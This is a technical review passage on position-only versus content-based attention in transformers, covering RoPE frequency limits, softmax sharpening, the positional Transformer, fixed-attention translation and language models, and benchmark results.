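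When a head retrieves by content, the gap need not shrink as the sequence grows. Suppose the keys represent m letters, spaced evenly around a circle, and the head doesn't use rotation. The gap is then 1 − cos(2π/m), which is 0.29 for eight letters at any sequence length. If RoPE turns the vectors by θ per token, the limit in the theorem becomes 1 − cos(2π/m − nθ), which falls slowly when θ is small. For large m, the gap without rotation is about 2π²/m², the same formula as for position with m in place of n, so a one-frequency positional head behaves like a content head whose alphabet grows with the sequence.

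Content loses its advantage when the items to compare can be arbitrarily close. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained softmax networks to find the item with the highest priority in a set. Their scores were off by a few thousandths of the priority range, which made no visible difference among 16 items but determined the result among thousands, where the top priorities are much closer together. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, prove a general version for randomly placed keys. On a circle, the logits' scale must grow as n² for the head to select the closest key, the same rate as for one-frequency RoPE.

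### Too slow or too fast

The angle per token must therefore be large enough to separate neighbours but smaller than 2π/n, the limit given earlier, which falls as the sequence grows.

Urrutia and colleagues tried ten rotation angles in their 2025 one-head models, from no rotation to one full turn over the whole sequence. Angles that were too small caused errors mostly in the middle of the list.

They also proved that the target's weight follows this U shape. Softmax divides by a sum with one term per token, and nearer tokens contribute larger terms. Moving the target from position j to j + 1 adds a term for a token j places away and removes one for a token n − j places away. In the first half of the sequence, the added term is larger, so the sum grows and the target's weight falls. In the second half, the removed term is larger, so the weight rises. The proof requires an angle below 2π/n.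 At larger angles, the same geometry suggests that selection fails first for targets near the ends, since only they have tokens far enough away for the rotation to complete a turn.

Content lookup showed the opposite pattern when the frequency was too high, with the best accuracy in the middle. Urrutia and colleagues compare the U shape to "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to miss information in the middle of a long prompt. Their proof offers one possible mechanism, but language models have many heads and frequencies, and the team did not trace the models' errors to this cause.

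### The number and letter tasks on longer inputs

In 2026, Urrutia and colleagues tested their two trained 12-layer models on longer inputs. One model follows chains of numbers and the other follows chains of letters. They lengthened the inputs by adding symbols at the beginning, where the model never needs to look. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy at lengths up to 850, 53 times the original length, but the number model barely worked beyond its training length.

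In this test the distance from the query to the answer did not grow, so the number model must have failed because the extra tokens interfered. The average frequency in the number model's first four layers was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token, or one full turn about every seven tokens. At such frequencies, many distant tokens in a long input are rotated almost into line with the target. The letter model's layer averages were much lower, between 0.003 and 0.09.

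The theorem predicts which model does better, but not how long a sequence it can handle. Urrutia and colleagues plot the theorem's limit for the letter task up to length 100, using eight letters and an angle of 0.0027. If the plot is extended, the limit reaches zero at about 290 tokens, yet the model was still reliable at 850. Each of the model's heads has 64 frequencies, and a limit calculated for one average frequency doesn't apply to all of them combined. The same is true of the number model, so the theorem alone cannot explain its failure. Each result also comes from a single trained model, so we don't know how much the results would vary with other random initializations.

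### The same tasks in large language models

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-hop versions of both tasks to three commercial models with reasoning turned off. The prompts contained worked examples and asked for a single-token answer.

| List length | GPT-5.4, number | GPT-5.4, letter | GPT-5.5, number | GPT-5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
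| 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

All three models scored below 0.5 on the number task at length 32 and below 0.1 at length 100, which is about the score from guessing letters at random. They did much better on the letter task, although both GPT models had fallen to 0.5 or less by length 300.

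The pattern fits the theorem, but it is weak evidence about attention heads. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the heads of these models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed about half of the answers or more even in lists of 12, where crowded positions should hardly matter. They may never have learned to turn a written number into a distance, since predicting ordinary text seldom requires this, while finding an earlier copy of something constantly helps. In longer lists the answer can also be further back, so length and counting distance increase together, unlike in the test of the 12-layer models.

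The choice of models may also have widened the difference. Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16, and set no such condition for the number task. This cutoff excluded GPT-4.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They also left out Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 because these wrote out their reasoning on longer lists despite the instructions.

Urrutia and colleagues tested three models that have since been superseded, and they report no scores with reasoning on. Reasoning could change the result completely, because a model that first writes a number next to each item can then look up the number by content and no longer needs a head that selects by position.

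### Making softmax sharper

The simplest remedy for dispersion is to enlarge the logits as the sequence grows. One method, SSMax, multiplies them by s·log n, where n is the sequence length and s is an adjustable constant. If the target's logit exceeds all the others by a fixed gap g before scaling, its exponential becomes n^(sg) times as large as each of theirs. The target then keeps most of the weight at any length, provided sg is above 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers SSMax for models that search large collections of documents, where dispersion also hurts retrieval by content.

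A one-frequency RoPE head does not keep a fixed gap between its highest logit and the others as the sequence grows. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right scaling depends on how many logits are close to the highest. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose logits are within t of the highest, including the highest itself. The logits must grow in proportion to the largest value of log N(t)/t. In a RoPE head with the angle 2π/n, the two logits closest to the target's are within 2π²/n² of it, so the required scale grows as n². Going from 10 tokens to 100 therefore requires logits a hundred times larger, although log n only doubles.

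How the scale grows with sequence length n also differs between language models. When Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens, it did best with a scale proportional to (log n)² or slightly more. A 124-million-parameter GPT that learned its own scale for each length ended up near the square root of log n.

Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that attention with one such function, entmax, can keep the same pattern however many irrelevant tokens are added. But the irrelevant tokens need clearly lower logits, so entmax doesn't help a head that gives its target and neighbours nearly equal logits.

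One can also put all the attention weight on the token with the highest logit. A network that Mohsenvand trained to find the highest priority got only 42% of sets right at 4,096 items. With the same parameters but all the weight on the highest logit, it got at least 99.96% right, so it had learned the right comparisons and its errors came almost entirely from softmax. This method works only if the correct token has the highest logit. Veličković and colleagues warn that in trained Transformers it sometimes doesn't, and that putting all the weight on one token can then lower accuracy.

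### Using several frequencies

Adding a second frequency widens the gaps. Suppose a head has to find one position among 100. One frequency turns by 36° per token and repeats every ten tokens, while the other turns by 3.6° and repeats every hundred. The fast one separates neighbours, and the slow one separates positions ten tokens apart. If each contributes half of the peak, the smallest gap is 0.095, compared with 0.002 for the slow frequency alone. A gap of 5 then needs a scale of about 52 instead of 2,500.

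The arc argument extends to m frequencies, where the limit shrinks only as n^(−2/m). Bruno and colleagues' result has the same form. For random keys on a sphere in d dimensions, the required scale grows as n^(2/(d−1)), so in a head with a hundred dimensions it hardly grows with n.

The RoPE heads of Singh and colleagues had 32 frequencies. If all contribute equally, the neighbour's logit is about 3.4% below the peak at any sequence length, and tokens four or more places from the target reach at most 67% to 79% of the peak, depending on the range of frequencies. This helps explain why their heads kept selecting the token at the right distance, but not why the number model of Urrutia and colleagues, with 64 frequencies, failed to do so. Training may not combine the available frequencies well. A model trained on 17-token sequences is never penalised for a high logit 40 places away, because those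 sequences have no token that far away. The copying task also needed only one distance, which may have made a good combination easier to learn.

A head can also use different frequencies for different purposes. Urrutia and colleagues built a head that finds the most recent occurrence of a symbol. It uses a frequency of zero to match content and a slow frequency to favour recent tokens. Trained models with two frequencies learned this task as long as the second wasn't too fast, but models with only one frequency did not.

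### Changing the position numbers in training

Positions beyond the training length are unfamiliar to a model only if training always numbers the tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) gives each training sequence random position numbers from a much wider range, in increasing order. A model trained this way on sequences of up to 40 tokens reached high accuracy on lengths 41 to 500. It reached that accuracy sooner than a model trained directly on lengths of up to 500, because short sequences allowed nearly eight times as many training steps per second. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) adapted the idea to already trained language models, widening the range step by step during fine-tuning.

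Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, removed the upper limit on sequence length. During training, they use random fractions between 0 and 1 as token positions, and at inference they space the positions evenly over the same range. With sinusoidal encoding, their model copied inputs twice the training length with about 80% accuracy, while a model without positional encoding reached about 20% at one and a half times the training length. Accuracy still declined on longer inputs, and they suggest also scaling the logits according to input length.

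Random numbering has a price for the heads discussed here, because it changes what a single head can identify from the numbers alone.

| Numbering in training | "The first three tokens" | "Three tokens back" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, … | Always the same numbers | Always the same difference |
| Consecutive, from a random start | Numbers vary | Always the same difference |
| Random, in increasing order | Numbers vary | Difference varies |

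With random fractions, the first three of ten tokens have average positions of 0.09, 0.18 and 0.27. A head that learns to select these three by reading everything up to 0.3 would read six tokens in a sequence of twenty. The method therefore suits tasks that depend on order better than those that depend on an exact index, unless other layers recover the count. Wang and colleagues' redrawn position vectors avoid this problem because the input specifies which vectors to look for.

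Consecutive position numbers from a random start preserve distances, but this isn't enough when the right distance depends on the sequence length. When two numbers are added, for example, the digits to combine are further apart if the numbers are longer. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) solves this by giving digits with the same place value the same position number. In 653 + 049, both hundreds digits might get 6, both tens digits 7 and both units digits 8, and the digits of the answer get matching numbers. A head can then find the digits it needs by a fixed difference in position number, however long the operands are.

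Cho and colleagues' one-layer models, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, added 200-digit numbers with a median accuracy above 95%. Those trained on up to 10 digits reached 70 digits. Models with ordinary numbering from a random start did not extend well to longer numbers, even though training had covered all their position vectors. Cho and colleagues also prove that one layer with two heads can add numbers whose length is exponential in the embedding dimension. But the method requires fixing the highest position number before training and knowing in advance which tokens belong together.

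## What is gained and lost when attention is made position-only by design?

A Transformer with position-only attention in every layer handles numbers larger than those in its training data far better than a standard Transformer does, but it is worse at finding a token by its content. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *Positional Attention* and called it the positional Transformer.

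### The positional Transformer

A standard head computes its attention weights from the matrix X, which holds one token state per row:

A = softmax(XW_Q (XW_K)ᵀ).

The positional Transformer uses a matrix P of position vectors instead:

A = softmax(PW_Q (PW_K)ᵀ).

In both models, only the position-position term remains of the four terms in each logit. P is the same in every layer, but each head has its own query and key matrices and can learn its own pattern. After training, A is the same for every input, so every head passes the permutation test. The head returns AXW_V, so its output still depends on the input through the values.

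When the attention matrix A is constant, the attention step is a linear function of the data, so any nonlinear computation has to happen in the feed-forward layers, which process one position at a time.

### Sorting with fixed attention

A fixed schedule of comparisons can sort a list, so sorting doesn't require attention that depends on the data, even though where a number should go depends on the other numbers. In odd-even sort, one of the examples Back de Luca and colleagues give, neighbouring positions read each other's numbers, then the left position keeps the smaller and the right keeps the larger.

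| Round | Positions compared | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2 with 3 | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| 3 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 2 with 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The second column is the same for every list, so fixed attention can do the reading. The feed-forward layers work out which number is smaller with only four ReLU neurons (a ReLU passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero). The paper gives n − 1 rounds for n numbers, but this example shows that the method can need n.

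The paper's main theorem extends the idea to a general model of parallel computing called Massively Parallel Computation. In that model, N machines with limited memory work in rounds. In each round, a machine computes on what it holds and then sends messages to any machines, and the choice of recipients can depend on the data. The theorem shows that a positional Transformer with 2R⌈log₂ N⌉ layers can approximate any such R-round computation to any accuracy. The Transformer needs N + 1 positions and twice as many heads per layer as a machine has memory slots.

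The logarithm arises because the proof routes messages through a Beneš network, a fixed wiring pattern from telephone engineering. The machines are numbered in binary, and at each step a machine can exchange messages only with the one whose number differs from its own in one particular digit. With eight machines, three digits are enough to connect any two machines, and passing through the digits forwards and then backwards avoids collisions. One round with eight machines takes six layers. Back de Luca and colleagues compare this to a postal system, in which letters reach any address through fixed routes and sorting stations.

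A positional Transformer can also imitate a standard one. To imitate a standard model with N tokens and L layers, the construction uses a number of layers proportional to L log N and a number of positions proportional to N². Back de Luca and colleagues point out that the N² comes from the earlier simulation they build on, and that more efficient constructions may exist.

For some tasks, the extra layers can make the answer more precise. One layer of standard attention can approximate the minimum of a list of n numbers by giving the smallest number nearly all the weight. A positional Transformer needs log₂ n layers to compare the numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, but it can find the exact minimum.

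### Numbers ten times larger than in training

Back de Luca and colleagues trained both kinds of model on five tasks, mostly with lists of eight numbers. In four tasks, the output at each position was a statistic of the list up to that point: the sum, the minimum, the median, or the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. The fifth task was sorting. The training numbers lay between −2 and 2, and the test range was up to ten times wider. The standard model received one-hot position vectors alongside the numbers, so it could also have learned position-only attention.

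For three of the tasks, the paper reports the median squared error, adjusted for the larger scale. The last column gives the error after briefly training only the value matrices further on the larger numbers.

| Task | Model | Training range | Ten times larger | After retraining the value matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | Positional | 0.000006 | 0.0013 | 0.00001 |
| Running sum | Standard | 0.000005 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
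| Running minimum | Positional | 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |
| Running minimum | Standard | 0.000002 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Sorting | Positional | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| Sorting | Standard | 0.0009 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

On familiar numbers, the standard model was better at finding the minimum and worse at sorting. On the larger numbers, its errors were about 350 to 830 times those of the positional model. Plots for the median and the largest run show the same ranking.

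Scaling explains much of this. If the attention weights are fixed and the ReLU layers have no bias terms, multiplying every input by ten multiplies every vector in the network by ten, including the output. The right answers to all five tasks scale the same way. For example, multiplying a list of numbers by ten multiplies its sum and median by ten. So if such a network is exactly right on small numbers, it is also right on large ones. Real networks do have bias terms, which may be why the positional model's error on sums still rose about 200-fold.

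In a standard head, the numbers also enter the logits. The content-content term multiplies a number from the query by one from the key, so it grows a hundredfold when the inputs grow tenfold. A term of 0.05, which hardly matters in training, becomes 5, the size of the margin that kept the hand-built summing head on its three positions. Back de Luca and colleagues saw such changes in a standard model trained to sort. When they doubled the numbers in a test list, the attention patterns in the deeper layers already looked very different. This also fits the last column of the table, because new value matrices cannot correct attention to the wrong positions.

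Further experiments make other explanations less likely. Smaller standard models did not close the gap, so excess capacity is probably not the cause. Using RoPE in the standard model helped, but not nearly enough to close it. The positional model also did worse when its token states included position vectors as well as the numbers. This follows from the scaling argument, since a position vector doesn't grow with the data.

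The paper also bounds the gap between training error and error on new data from the same range. For standard attention, the bound has an extra factor that depends on the size of the query and key matrices and grows exponentially with depth. Position-only attention removes that factor. But the rest of the bound also grows exponentially with depth, so the advantage can disappear on a task that needs more layers. In practice, both models did well within the training range.

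All these tests make the numbers larger without making the lists longer. The position vectors are one-hot and fixed in advance, and Back de Luca and colleagues name longer inputs as a limitation. The benefit applies to numerical inputs, whereas a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so its inputs don't become ten times larger.

### Finding a token by its content

Standard attention did much better than positional attention on a task that requires following a chain of matches. The model gets a row of 30 letters, finds the previous occurrence of the current letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this up to three times. Standard models with three layers had almost no error on new sequences from the training alphabet. Positional models needed many more layers and more training data to come close.

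Both models failed when tested on letters that never occurred in training. This is weak evidence about attention, because each letter has its own learned embedding, and training had never adjusted the new letters' embeddings or taught the models to output those letters.

A network with position-only heads can retrieve by content if its feed-forward layers do the matching. Suppose the input is a list of key-value pairs, one pair per token, followed by a token with the key to look up. In the first layer, a position-only head copies the last token's key to every pair. The feed-forward layer then compares the two keys at each pair and replaces the value with zero unless they match. In the second layer, the last token averages the values from all the pairs and multiplies the result by the number of pairs, which gives the value for its key. Urrutia and colleagues' theorem that a purely positional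 head cannot retrieve by content therefore doesn't extend to networks with feed-forward layers between such heads.

This construction fails under a causal mask. The pairs come before the lookup token and cannot attend to it, so the last token has to store all the pairs and search them. The Beneš routing also needs messages to travel in both directions. Back de Luca and colleagues used a causal mask in the letter task, so their theorem doesn't cover that experiment, and the mask may account for much of the positional model's difficulty.

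Another of their experiments mixes lookup with arithmetic. The input pairs eight labels with numbers, such as "Cat5" with 1.23, and adds two distracting labels. The model must give the minimum or sum of the numbers for four of the labels. The test used new label numbers and larger values. The positional model had lower errors than both the standard model and a fine-tuned GPT-2. The new labels use familiar characters, unlike the new letters in the chain task.

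### Fixed mixing in translation

The simplest way to make attention position-only is to fix the weights before training. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) gives each head a bell curve of weights centred on the current token or one of its neighbours. A head centred on the current token gives that token a weight of 0.40, each adjacent token 0.24, and each token two positions away 0.054.

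A translation model uses self-attention to pass information between tokens in the same sentence, and cross-attention to pass information from the source sentence to the translation. You and colleagues made cross-attention position-only as well by centring the curves on the corresponding place in the source, adjusted for the average difference in sentence length.

| Translation (BLEU) | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed |
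|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large dataset | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| English–French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 |
| English–Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 |
| English–Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 |

Fixed self-attention lowers translation scores only slightly. Removing self-attention altogether cut the English–Romanian score to 27.0, so the fixed windows supplied nearly all of its benefit. Fixed cross-attention lowers scores much more, and it halved the score for Japanese, whose word order differs greatly from that of English. Adding a single learned cross-attention head in the last layer brought the English–Romanian score back up from 25.5 to 30.4.

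You et al. also found that learned attention was better at long-distance linguistic relations, such as agreement between a verb and its distant subject. Replacing learned self-attention with fixed patterns made decoding only 6% faster, because most of the computing time goes to the feed-forward layers.

*Synthesizer* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) lets the model learn its fixed patterns. In the "Random Synthesizer", each head has a table R with one number for each pair of positions, and its attention weights are softmax(R) for every input. The numbers start out random. Training them gave an English–German translation score of 27.27, against 27.67 for a standard Transformer. Leaving them untrained gave 23.89, so it matters which positions a head attends to.

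MLP-Mixer, an image model from 2021, works similarly. Tay and colleagues describe their model as a version of MLP-Mixer with several heads and a softmax. Both models have weights for a fixed number of positions, which suits images of a standard size better than text.

### Fixed mixing in language models

Position-only attention hurts text prediction more than translation. When Tay and colleagues replaced content-based attention with learned tables of attention weights, perplexity rose from 38.2 to 40.6. With untrained random tables, it rose to 50.5.

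Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, tested position-only attention in 24-layer models with 500 million parameters. The models computed all queries and keys from one fixed sequence of either random vectors or real text, so the attention weights were the same for every input, but the values still came from the actual input. In one of the tests, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which usually requires information from well before it.

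| Attention | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard in all layers | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Fixed in all layers, from random vectors | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| Fixed in all layers, from real text | 79.1 | 1.4% |
| Fixed in every other layer, from random vectors | 39.3 | 22.0% |
| Fixed in every other layer, from real text | 38.5 | 20.3% |
| None in every other layer | 45.8 | 20.8% |

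With fixed attention everywhere, the models nearly lost the ability to use distant context. With standard attention in every other layer, they recovered almost completely. In the model in the last row, an equally large feed-forward block replaced attention in half of the layers, and perplexity rose to 45.8. Fixed mixing therefore accounts for most of the difference in perplexity but makes no clear difference on LAMBADA.

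Perplexity alone may not reveal what a model loses when its attention is position-only. Xue and colleagues kept standard attention only in the last layer and used fixed attention derived from random vectors in the rest. Performance on most tests stayed comparable, but accuracy on LAMBADA fell to zero.

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of untrained attention, which helps to separate the effect of content from the effect of learning. In the MixiT model, the attention weights are random constants. In the Frozen-QK model, the query and key matrices stay at their random starting values, but the attention weights still depend on the tokens.

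| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value by its key, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Following a chain of matches | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Log perplexity on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

MixiT fails at retrieval because its weights ignore content. Lack of training doesn't explain the failure, since Frozen-QK succeeds without training its query and key matrices. Addition works with constant weights because all the numbers have ten digits, so the digits to combine are always in the same places. The sentiment of a review depends more on its words than on their arrangement.

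Dong and colleagues attribute MixiT's limits to its constant attention weights, which make attention linear. The attention step is linear, but MixiT also has trained feed-forward layers, which can supply the missing nonlinearity, as the two-layer lookup above shows. The causal mask and the random choice of attention weights probably matter too.

### Keeping position and content apart

A model can also have both kinds of selection and keep them separate. Tay and colleagues did this inside the logit by adding their fixed table to the usual dot product:

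softmax(α₁R + α₂QKᵀ).

The model learns α₁, which scales a table of position scores R, and α₂, which scales the content scores. The two add up to 1. If α₂ is zero, the head is position-only, and if R is constant, the table has no effect. Otherwise, each token's weight is proportional to a position factor times a content factor, a split that also describes GPT-2's first layer.

| Task (overlap with reference text, ROUGE-L) | Standard | Fixed table only | Both |
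|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles | 35.77 | 33.10 | 35.95 |
| Continuing a dialogue | 13.38 | 15.00 | 14.79 |

Combining the fixed table with dot products recovers what the table alone loses on summarising. On dialogue, the table does better alone, so matching by content may have hurt performance there. In English–German translation, combining learned tables with dot products raised the score by 0.8 points. Part of such gains may come from the combined model's larger size, because it keeps the query and key matrices and adds a number for every pair of positions in every head.

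Keeping content and position in separate terms, QKᵀ and R, doesn't protect a head against large numbers as the positional Transformer does. When the inputs grow, QKᵀ grows with them while R stays the same, so content comes to determine which tokens the head selects. R also cannot express a rule such as "a query token 5 reads position 5", where the position depends on the query's content. QKᵀ can still express this rule if the token vectors include position.

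In the models where they fixed a quarter of the heads midway through training, Li and colleagues instead separated position and content by head. Each fixed head has the logit a(j) + r(i − j), where a is a preference for certain absolute positions and r is a preference for certain distances. This takes two numbers per position instead of one for every pair of positions.

Training the 124-million-parameter model with a context of about 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000 reduced the already small rise in perplexity to 0.45%. In a one-billion-parameter model, the rise was 0.51%, and training steps were 6.8% faster after the change. The exact pattern mattered little at this rate. In one comparison, average patterns raised perplexity by 0.66%, while the worst of four alternatives, which included a randomly generated pattern, raised it by 0.78%. This makes sense because the method picks heads that mostly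 spread their attention widely.

The fixed heads even seemed to help with retrieval. Li and colleagues trained several versions of the smaller model to look up values among eight key-value pairs, then tested them on 64 pairs in a sequence of the same length. The model with fixed heads got 54% right, while the standard model and two versions with heads removed got 26% to 29%. The advantage did not extend to longer sequences, where the versions with heads removed did better. Fixing the heads of a standard model that had already learned the task also did not consistently produce the advantage.
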